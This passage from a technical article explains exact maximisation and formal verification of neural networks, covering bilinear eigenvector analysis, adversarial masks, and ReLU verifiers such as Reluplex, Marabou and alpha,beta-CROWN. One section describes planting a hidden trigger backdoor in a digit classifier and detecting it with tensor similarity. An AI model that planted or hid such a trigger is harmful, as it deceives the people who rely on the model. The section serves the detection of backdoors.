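f(x) − f(y) = (x − y)ᵀ(λI − Q)(x − y) ≥ 0.

This identity is enough to certify the maximum. To find λ, we write b in the eigenvector basis, with coefficients bᵢ. The first condition then gives the coefficients of x as cᵢ = bᵢ / (2(λ − λᵢ)), and their squares must sum to 1. Above λ₁, this sum decreases as λ increases, so a program can find λ by bisection. If b has no component along q₁, the sum may be less than 1 even at λ₁. The solution then uses λ = λ₁ and adds enough of q₁ to give x length one.

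Suppose the second factor in the worked example gets a bias of 1, so that the neuron computes x₁(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Then b = (1, 0), and the conditions give λ ≈ 1.671 and x ≈ (0.958, 0.287), where the output is about 2.15. There is now also a false peak on the opposite side of the circle, at about (−0.827, −0.562), where the output is 0.32. Gradient ascent with small steps ends there from about 39% of random starts. The false peak satisfies the first condition with λ ≈ 0.735, but it fails the second because this λ is below the largest eigenvalue of Q, 1.207. Adding a single bias can therefore make gradient ascent miss the maximum, while the exact problem remains about as easy to solve as before.

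### When the input set is a box

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so the natural input set for images is a box. Over a box, maximising a quadratic can become a problem about a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs. We give each point i a variable xᵢ between −1 and 1, and maximise the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 over all edges. The function curves upwards in every variable, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every xᵢ is either −1 or 1. There, an edge contributes 1 if its two ends have different signs and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when we divide the points in two.

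That is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Approximate answers can be much easier to get. In *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, Hillar and Lim (2009) mention a fast algorithm by Goemans and Williamson that always finds a cut at least 0.878 times as large as the best one.

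The eigenvalue λ₁ still gives an upper bound on the maximum over the box. The box from −1 to 1 in d dimensions fits inside a ball of radius √d, so the maximum is at most dλ₁ when λ₁ is positive. For the original neuron without a bias, this bound is 2.41, while the true maximum is 2, at (1, 1).

NP-hardness also describes only the hardest cases, and trained networks may not be among them. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers whose outputs are quadratic in the pixels and checked whether any small change to an image could alter its label. They used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that can solve such quadratic problems exactly. It settled every case for 961 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values each and 460 small colour photographs with 3,072 each, at several sizes of permitted change. The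 digits took 4 to 17 seconds on average and the photographs took 88 to 328. The networks had only 16 hidden units, which limits Q to 32 nonzero eigenvalues, so these problems may have been unusually easy. For larger photographs with 27,648 values, Gurobi ran out of memory because it needs the full matrix Q.

### Eigenvectors of trained networks

Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues of Q usually dominate after training. If hundreds were of similar size, we could infer little from the top one about what a network has learned. Their digit classifier consisted of a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output. For each digit, they computed the interaction matrix of its score and projected the eigenvectors back onto the pixels. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large enough to matter, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy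 by about 0.01%.

Many of the eigenvectors look meaningful. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in two different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative ones respond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. Separately trained classifiers learned similar patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between their top eigenvectors (1 means the same direction).

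These pictures are closely related to worst-case inputs but not identical to them. The eigenvectors are exact maxima over vectors of fixed length after the embedding. Over images of fixed length, the exact maximum is the top eigenvector of EᵀQE, where E is the embedding matrix, which can be a different picture. Both kinds of maximum generally have negative pixels. The output depends on (q·x)², so it is the same for a pattern q and its negative −q.

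Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task whose answer was already known. The task came from an interpretability challenge, and the classifier has to answer "true" if an image resembles a hidden target image or the target's negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule by combining several methods, with access to the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target. The task suits the method unusually well, because a squared similarity is exactly what a quadratic layer computes. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

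Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack the digit classifier with adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that make a network misread the images they are added to. Eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so adding one to an image can raise several digits' scores at once. To avoid this, they took the pseudoinverse of the top ten positive eigenvectors, which gives, for each eigenvector, the smallest pattern that activates it by 1 and the others in the set by 0. Building the masks required no training and no runs of the network. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, even though the network had been trained on noisy images. In a second network, trained without noise, the eigenvectors showed that the network relied on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank, and a mask confined to those pixels also worked.

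The masks aren't proven worst cases. The pseudoinverse solves a different problem, and it ignores the negative eigenvectors and all the smaller positive ones. Another mask of the same size might do more damage. For a single image x₀, however, the exact answer is within reach. Let Q now be the interaction matrix, in terms of pixels, for the score of the wrong digit minus the score of the right one. Adding a change δ alters this difference by

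2(Qx₀)·δ + δᵀQδ,

which is a quadratic with a linear term. If δ may have any length up to ε, maximising this is again a trust-region problem, with the extra conditions that λ can't be negative and has to be zero if the best δ is shorter than ε. Nine such problems, one for each wrong digit, would give either a successful attack or a proof that none exists. The proof would cover changes of limited overall length. Adding the limits on pixel brightness would bring back the box.

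### A circuit in a language model

Pearce and colleagues also studied a six-layer language model with bilinear layers, which they had trained on simple children's stories. To find meaningful directions, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" at a time. One output feature in the fourth layer activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its interaction matrix works like an AND gate, because features that promote negative words interact strongly with negation features but neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature therefore needs both kinds to activate, and after "not" it changes the expected next word from "bad" to "good".

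Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two quantities produces such a pair, because ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strengthens the positive contribution. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors has a correlation with the feature's true activation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in a wider check on three language models, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximation on inputs where the feature was active.

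That result depends on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. The eigenvalues also limit how wrong the approximation can be on an unusual input, which a correlation doesn't. If we keep only k eigenvectors, the output for an input of length ρ changes by at most ρ² times the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds of this kind from the weights that a circuit leaves out, and for one layer the proof is immediate.

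### What depth does

A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratic functions together, which gives polynomials of degree four, and L stacked layers give degree 2ᴸ. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, raises the degree faster. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a bilinear version of attention, a polynomial of degree five that replaces the usual softmax function with a product of two linear patterns. One block of this attention followed by a bilinear layer has degree ten, so twelve blocks have degree 10¹², leaving normalisation aside.

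The exact method does not extend beyond polynomials of degree two. Hillar and Lim proved that it is NP-hard to compute the spectral norm of a three-dimensional array of numbers, which is analogous to the largest absolute eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix. This remains true for symmetric arrays, where the norm equals the maximum of a cubic polynomial over inputs of length one. Guaranteeing a relative error within about 1/(2N²), where N is the size of the problem's description, is also NP-hard, though this does not rule out efficient methods for cruder approximations. They also showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative.

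Finding the exact maximum can be NP-hard with only two bilinear layers. Suppose the first layer squares each input entry and the second sums 2xᵢ²xⱼ² over all edges (i, j) of a graph. If the input has length one, its squared entries are nonnegative and add up to 1, so a theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives the maximum as 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Finding k is a standard NP-hard problem. ReLU networks are also hard to maximize exactly, but for a different reason.

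### Bounds for deeper polynomials

Upper bounds are still possible. Suppose the graph has just two points, joined by an edge, so that f(x) = 2x₁²x₂². Then

½(x₁² + x₂²)² − f(x) = ½(x₁² − x₂²)².

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Inputs of length one satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1, so f is at most ½ for these inputs. The input with x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2 reaches that value, so the maximum is exactly ½.

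A sum-of-squares certificate proves that a polynomial f of degree four stays below c by writing c‖x‖⁴ − f(x) as a sum of squares of quadratics. To find one, a program searches for a positive semidefinite matrix G for which c‖x‖⁴ − f(x) = m(x)ᵀG m(x), where m(x) lists all products of two inputs. For a quadratic f, the list is just x and the matrix is cI − Q, so the eigenvalue certificate is the simplest case.

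Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so the best bound of this kind can lie above the true maximum. Allowing squares of higher degree tightens the bound but takes increasing amounts of computation. The matrices are also very large. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 products of two pixels, so G has about 47 billion distinct entries even for two layers.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use branch and bound instead. In their polynomial networks, each layer multiplies by a new linear function of the original input, so the degree rises by one per layer and doesn't double. The verifier looks for the lowest value of g, the score of the right label minus that of a wrong one, over a box in which each pixel zᵢ runs from lᵢ to uᵢ. It replaces g with

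g(z) + α Σᵢ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ).

Inside the box the added term is never positive, so the new function lies on or below g. The term also adds upward curvature, which makes the new function convex if α is large enough. Gradient descent then finds its global minimum, which is a valid lower bound on g. Ordinary PGD on g searches for a witness. If neither the bound nor the search settles the question, the verifier halves the box along its widest side and repeats both steps on each half. The gap between g and the new function is at most α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths, so it shrinks as the boxes do.

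On quadratic classifiers, this method was much faster than Gurobi, taking 1 to 2 seconds on the smaller images, though it ran out of time on up to 16 of the 961 digits. It also handled the larger photographs that Gurobi couldn't. Results were nearly as good for a convolutional network of degree four on handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.015, the verifier proved 96.3% of images safe, and the true share was at most 96.4%.

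Results were poor for polynomial networks of higher degree. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared polynomial networks with ReLU networks of about the same size, using published results for β-CROWN, a leading ReLU verifier. Each pair of figures below gives the share of images proved safe, then the share that no attack had broken.

| Degree | Parameters | Polynomial network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
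| 5 | 118,000 | 24.7% / 81.1% | 69.9% / 84.2% |
| 5 | 318,000 | 88.0% / 91.1% | 77.4% / 90.1% |
| 8 | 151,000 | 0.0% / 80.2% | 62.0% / 82.0% |
| 8 | 440,000 | 0.6% / 91.6% | 73.5% / 91.1% |

The difficulty is choosing α, which requires estimating how sharply g can curve anywhere in the box. The verifier makes this estimate with interval arithmetic, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer, and by degree eight the estimates are nearly useless. The two verifiers ran under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that being a polynomial makes a deep network easier to verify.

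### Whether bilinear models are good enough to use

An exact method for bilinear layers matters more if people have a reason to build models with them. These layers are usually compared with SwiGLU, a layer in many leading language models that also multiplies two linear functions but first passes one of them through a smooth activation function. Pearce and colleagues found that, on children's stories, SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear layer's final loss (its prediction error). With equal training time, their losses were almost the same, at 1.336 and 1.337. The researchers also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the activation function during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained without the change, and the gap was still closing.

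Bilinear layers compare less well on small image tasks. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) report that they reach 84.6% accuracy on pictures of clothing, against 86.8% for SwiGLU, and have a much higher loss. On children's stories, they too found near parity. Their new activation function closes most of the gap on images, and the top eigenvectors look much the same. But the layer's output is then no longer quadratic, so its largest eigenvalue is no longer a proven maximum.

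Fully polynomial transformers need bilinear attention as well. In training runs with about 500 million parameters, bilinear layers did about as well as SwiGLU, and models that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. However, those models had about 10% more parameters, and at smaller sizes the polynomial versions did much worse. Nothing comparable exists at the scale of today's leading models.

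### Averages are easier than maxima

The average of a deep polynomial can be computed even when its maximum is infeasible to compute. For a quadratic, the average of xᵀQx over inputs with independent standard normal entries is the sum of Q's eigenvalues, which equals the sum of its diagonal entries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend this idea to deep polynomial networks. Their measure, tensor similarity, compares two networks by averaging the product of their outputs over such inputs. They compute it from the weights alone, one layer at a time, without writing out the full polynomial.

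One test of tensor similarity used a hidden trigger. A one-layer bilinear network was trained to read house numbers, then trained further on data in which any image with a small black diamond was labeled a 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, versions of the network were grouped by whether they came from before or after the attack, and the average similarity between the groups was subtracted from the average similarity within them. The difference was 0.09 when comparing outputs on ordinary images, 0.15 when comparing weights directly, and 0.24 with tensor similarity. Tensor similarity gave a difference of 0.43 for the part of the network that computes the score for 9.

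Tensor similarity requires a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, and it detects that something changed without producing the trigger. Because it is an average, a high similarity also doesn't rule out a steep rise in the output on a few inputs. In a one-layer network, the worst case can also be computed exactly. The change in the score for 9 is a quadratic, and maximizing it over inputs of fixed length would identify the input on which the extra training raised that score the most. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied tensor similarity to a two-layer transformer made only of bilinear attention, for which no such exact maximum is available.

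A polynomial formula also doesn't make a model easy to understand. As of 2026, researchers who specialise in these transformers still struggle to work out how small ones perform simple language tasks, and they haven't interpreted one the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters.

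## Exact maxima of piecewise-linear networks

Unlike a quadratic layer, which applies one formula to every input, a ReLU network applies a different linear formula in each region of its input space. Linear formulas are easy to maximise, so the difficulty comes from the number of regions.

### One linear program per pattern

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. If we fix which ReLUs are on, each layer is a linear function of the previous one, so the whole network is a linear function of its input x. This choice is correct only for those x where every ReLU that is on receives a value of at least zero and every ReLU that is off receives a value of at most zero. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in x. Together with the limits on X, they define a polytope, a region with flat sides such as a polygon or a cube. Maximising a linear function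 over a polytope is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly.

The earlier example, f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], has two ReLUs and therefore four patterns.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs | Formula for f | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1.0 |
| Off | Off | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0.6 to 1 | 3x − 1.8 | 1.2 |
| On | On | None | | |

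The largest of these answers, 1.2, is the exact maximum. The last pattern is impossible because it requires both x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.

With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, so settling one ReLU in advance halves the worst-case number. Many patterns may be impossible, but a solver has to prove that too. More generally, U undecided neurons with K linear pieces each have up to K^U patterns (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method avoids exponential growth in every case. Practical solvers try to rule out most patterns without checking them individually.

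### The mixed-integer encoding

One way to do this is to put all the patterns into a single problem. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that z always lies between L and U. If L ≥ 0 the ReLU is always on, and if U ≤ 0 it is always off. These ReLUs are called stable, and each needs only one equation, y = z or y = 0. The others are unstable. For each unstable ReLU, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

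y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), y ≤ U·a.

When a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ z. Combined with the second, it gives y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When a = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0. Combined with the first, it gives y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the values a ReLU can produce. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves this and gives a similar encoding for max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers.

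The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers start by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. The third and fourth inequalities then allow the largest y when a = (z − L)/(U − L), which gives

y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of y against z, this line and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z enclose a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). This is the triangle relaxation, and most ReLU verifiers use some form of it.

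### Why L and U decide the running time

The triangle is least accurate at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the relaxation allows outputs up to −LU/(U − L). This gap is 0.5 if z lies between −1 and 1, and 50 if the only known limits are −100 and 100. Loose limits also leave more ReLUs unstable. The limits get looser with depth, because each layer's limits depend on those of the previous layer.

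The fastest way to find L and U is interval arithmetic, which sets every term in a neuron's weighted sum to its own highest or lowest value. This ignores that the terms depend on the same inputs. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one to maximise z and one to minimise it, gives tighter bounds. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for the ReLUs that remain unstable.

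They measured how much the limits L and U matter on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Solving the main problem took 0.08 seconds per image on average, but 56 seconds when they computed L and U over all possible images instead of the small neighbourhood. In another test, they replaced L and U with −M and M, where M is the larger of |L| and |U|. The whole calculation, including the search for limits, then took about 1,300 times as long.

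The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to difficulty than network size. Solving for one image took 46 seconds in a classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, of which an average of 312 were unstable, and 136 seconds in a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, of which an average of 546 were unstable. The larger network had been trained to make its worst-case loss easy to bound, while the smaller one had been trained on adversarial examples.

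### A proof without a split

In the running example, the first ReLU has z = x − 0.6, which lies between −1.6 and 0.4. The triangle gives ReLU(x − 0.6) ≤ 0.2(x + 1). The second has z = −x, which lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.5(1 − x). Therefore

f(x) ≤ 0.6(x + 1) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.1x + 1.1.

This is at most 1.2 on [−1, 1], and f reaches 1.2 at x = 1, so the proof is complete. Bounding the two terms separately gave a bound of 2.2 and required a split. The new bound is tighter because each term's bound is now a function of x, so their sum accounts for the two terms peaking at opposite ends of the interval.

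The same proof works for the version with the narrow spike, where the first term is 1200·ReLU(x − 0.999). The ReLU's input z = x − 0.999 now lies between −1.999 and 0.001, so the triangle relaxation again bounds the first term above by 0.6(x + 1).

### A network that needs a split

The triangle is exact in that example because both ReLUs have positive weights and their limits are accurate at both ends of the interval. Subtracting a neuron can change this. Take

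h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1].

The network's output is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to zero at x = 1. The triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.5(x + 1), which at x = 0.5 is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The second ReLU can still be zero there, so the relaxed maximum is 0.75, although the true maximum is 0.5.

Splitting on the first ReLU closes the gap. If the first ReLU is off, then x ≤ 0, so the second is off too and h is zero. If it is on, its output is exactly x, and the relaxed maximum falls to 0.5. The second ReLU is still unstable in this case, but it needs no split. Its weight is negative, so the maximum depends only on the lower bound on its output, and the lower edges of the triangle match the ReLU exactly.

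In a large network, hundreds of unstable neurons may each contribute a small error of this kind. Later layers can add these errors together and multiply them by large weights. The verifier then has to keep splitting until every remaining case has a low enough bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found a limit on how tight the bounds can be for a large class of methods that relax each activation function separately. For a single ReLU with known L and U, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains its graph, so no such method can use a tighter relaxation. In the example, none of them can prove a bound on h below 0.75 without splitting. Salman and colleagues also proved that the same limit applies to a multiplier-based method that appears to use the original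 network without relaxing it.

Researchers measured this limit by solving the relaxation exactly, using separate linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. This took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on attacked images, the best relaxation failed to certify 62% of test images. A version that needed less computation failed on 71%. A mixed-integer solver given up to an hour per problem left only 34% uncertified, so much of the failure came from the relaxation. For a network of the same shape trained to make such proofs easier, the best relaxation left 17% uncertified, compared with 14% for exact verification.

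The barrier therefore depends on how developers train the network, and it applies only to methods that treat neurons separately. Relaxing several neurons together is one way to overcome it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a tighter relaxation is possible even for a single neuron. The triangle limits y using only the weighted sum z. Many combinations of inputs can give the same z, so limits that use the individual inputs can exclude more impossible values.

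### Reluplex and Marabou

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, is designed to delay splitting for as long as possible. It is based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts with values that break some of the limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

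Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero.

1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. To make the sum correct, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible, so the solver raises its input to 0.5.
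4. This requires x = 0.5, which makes the second ReLU's input −0.5. Its output is already zero, as it should be, so x = 0.5 is a witness.

The solver never had to split either ReLU into separate on and off cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU only when repairs keep failing, which in the experiments meant after it had repaired the same ReLU five times. It also tightened the limits L and U as it ran, and after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

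Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks to check, for example, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property bounds a maximum over a large range of situations instead of the neighbourhood of one example. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 1.5 million splits in total, or some 37,000 per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. They weren't fully rigorous, because the program used rounded arithmetic and only monitored the accumulated error.

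Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but has since replaced the original repair procedure with one called DeepSoI (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLUs are from correct behaviour and tries to reduce the total over the relaxed problem. A total of zero means the solver has found a witness. If DeepSoI gets stuck, the solver splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most.

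Marabou can also write out a proof when no violation exists. The proof is a tree of cases, and each case at the end of a branch has a list of multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction. For the impossible pattern in the first table, the inequalities are x ≥ 0.6 and −x ≥ 0. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.6, so both multipliers are 1. A checking program only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the tree covers every case. Some deductions about ReLUs need small proofs of their own. Newer work extends the approach to other network designs, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks.

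### Mixed-integer solvers

A mixed-integer solver uses branch and bound on the variables a. It solves the relaxed problem, picks a variable a whose value is strictly between 0 and 1, and splits the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1. Each case is a relaxed problem with one fewer undecided ReLU.

It also looks for cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but some relaxed solutions break. In the example with h, let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). Then y₁ − y₂ can never exceed 0.5, yet the relaxed solution has y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0. Adding the cut y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5 gives

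h = (y₁ − y₂) − y₂ ≤ 0.5,

which proves the exact maximum without any split. The cut gets past the barrier because it involves two neurons at once.

These solvers are useful partly because many other industries need them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that the best ones have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Their weakness on neural networks is that each step takes a lot of computation. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) attributes the difficulty to the weak relaxation and to dense constraints, since each neuron is usually connected to every neuron in the layer before. Linear programs of this kind are slow to solve and hard to run on GPUs.

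### Bound propagation in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN mostly avoids solving linear programs. Its basic method, called CROWN, starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. To get an upper bound, it uses the upper line, U(z − L)/(U − L), for a ReLU with a positive weight. For one with a negative weight, it uses a lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The output now has a linear bound in terms of the ReLUs' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. Repeating the substitution layer by layer gives a bound in terms of the network's input,

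f(x) ≤ w·x + c.

If each entry of x can differ from x₀ by at most ε, the maximum of the right-hand side is w·x₀ + c + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

The slopes matter. For h, the first ReLU has a positive weight and the second a negative one, so

h(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x.

On [−1, 1], this gives a bound of 3.0 with α = 1, 1.0 with α = 0, and 0.75 with α = 0.25, which equals the best bound from the triangle. In a large network, the verifier finds good slopes by following the gradient of the bound with respect to α, which improves a certificate instead of a witness. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof is correct wherever the search stops or gets stuck.

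After a split, the verifier must also account for the condition that defines each case. Suppose that in one case a ReLU is off, which means x ≤ 0, and that the upper bound for this case is 1 + x. CROWN would maximise it over all of [−1, 1] and get 2 at x = 1, which is outside the case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound. Since −x is never negative in this case, 1 + x − βx is also a valid upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives the correct maximum of 1. The verifier optimises β along with α.

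The same multipliers detect impossible cases. For the case with x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0, the verifier can add β(x − 0.6) + β(−x), which equals −0.6β. The bound falls without limit as β grows, which proves the case is empty. CROWN with splits but without β can't detect such cases, so it isn't complete. Wang and colleagues prove that their version is complete. They also prove that, for fixed L and U, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the same splits. Their method can sometimes give a tighter bound than that linear program, because it can also use α and β to tighten L and U for the hidden neurons.

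The verifier chooses the next split by estimating how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound. Under a stronger rule, it also tests the most promising candidates before choosing. The verifier handles many cases at once on a GPU. On one set of image classifiers, Wang and colleagues' verifier examined about 208,000 cases per problem in two minutes on average, compared with about 1,000 in 40 minutes for an older verifier based on linear programs. If a verifier can compute this many bounds, each one needn't be as tight as possible.

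Mixed-integer solvers still do better on some problems because of their cuts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, found problems on which leading verifiers ran out of time but a general solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without any splits. They extended bound propagation to accept any linear cut, including those involving neurons in distant layers or the on-off variables a. Their method runs a mixed-integer solver on CPUs to find cuts, with its own splitting turned off, while the GPU works through the cases.

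The families of solver have since come to share more methods. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN as combining optimised slopes, split multipliers and two methods for cuts, with a mixed-integer program for smaller networks. Marabou uses CROWN-style bounds by default at every stage of its search, and can also pass the entire problem to the commercial solver Gurobi.

### Witnesses and certificates in one search

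Bounds alone can't show that a property is false, so a verifier also needs a way to find inputs that violate it. Gradient attacks usually take the least compute. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues first attacked each image with 200 steps of PGD and ran the verifier only on images where the attack failed.

The relaxed problem can also supply witnesses. Its solution includes an input x, and even if the solution's neuron values are impossible, running the real network on x gives an achievable output. For h, the relaxed maximum of 0.75 occurs at x = 0.5, where the network's output is 0.5, the true maximum. The verifier therefore finds the right witness before its first split and needs the split only to complete the certificate.

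When finding a maximum, a good witness can also shorten the proof, because branch and bound drops every case whose upper bound is no higher than the best witness's value so far. If a gradient search supplies a high value at the start, the verifier can drop more cases immediately. If the search misses the maximum, the proof takes longer but remains correct.

### Feature visualisation by integer programming

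Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used this approach for feature visualisation. They trained a small handwritten-digit classifier, with three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each, to 93% accuracy. For each unit, they computed the image that activates it most, allowing every pixel any brightness from black to white. Each image took at most one second to compute with a solver that first tightened L and U, and more than ten times as long without that step.

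The images showed no recognisable pattern. Fischetti and Jo also tried a preliminary gradient method, and it often failed to find any image that gave a unit an activation above zero. The flat part of the worked example suggests why, since a ReLU that is off has no gradient to follow.

The geometry helps explain why the exact images look meaningless. A linear program always has a maximum at a corner of its polytope. With 784 pixels, at least 784 of the polytope's sides meet at a corner. At most 16 of them can come from ReLUs, because no hidden unit in this network has more than 16 ReLUs before it. The rest are limits on pixel brightness. So each unit has a worst-case image in which at least 768 pixels are completely black or white, and nothing in the problem favours matching neighbouring pixels. The noise that Olah and colleagues saw in unregularised visualisations is therefore not necessarily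 a fault of gradient search. An exact method could impose smoothness by limiting the difference between neighbouring pixels. This is a linear constraint, so the maximum over smooth images would still be exact.

For larger networks, Fischetti and Jo report solving times for a related task, finding the smallest total change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. They limited each problem to five minutes on a laptop. The times in the table exclude the initial tightening of L and U, which the solver does once per network.

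| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Solved with the solver's own limits | Solved with tightened limits | Average time with tightened limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 171.1 s |

Networks with 100 to 200 ReLUs took an hour or more. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) reports a similar practical limit of about 100 hidden neurons for deep networks in an oil production problem.

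Tjeng and colleagues could handle a much larger network, with 107,496 ReLUs, mostly because their X was smaller. They allowed only small changes to a given image, which left most ReLUs stable. Feature visualisation allows every possible image, so few ReLUs are stable and the limits on the others are loose. Exact feature visualisation is therefore much harder than checking robustness around one image, even on the same network.

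This may be why the idea has had few direct successors. Zhu and Cangelosi's work on vision transformers still uses gradient ascent to a local maximum. Exact methods have spread more in other kinds of explanation. Wu and colleagues describe using Marabou to find sets of input features that alone guarantee a network's decision. *ARM-Explainer* (2025) cites a paper on explaining graph neural networks with mixed-integer programming.

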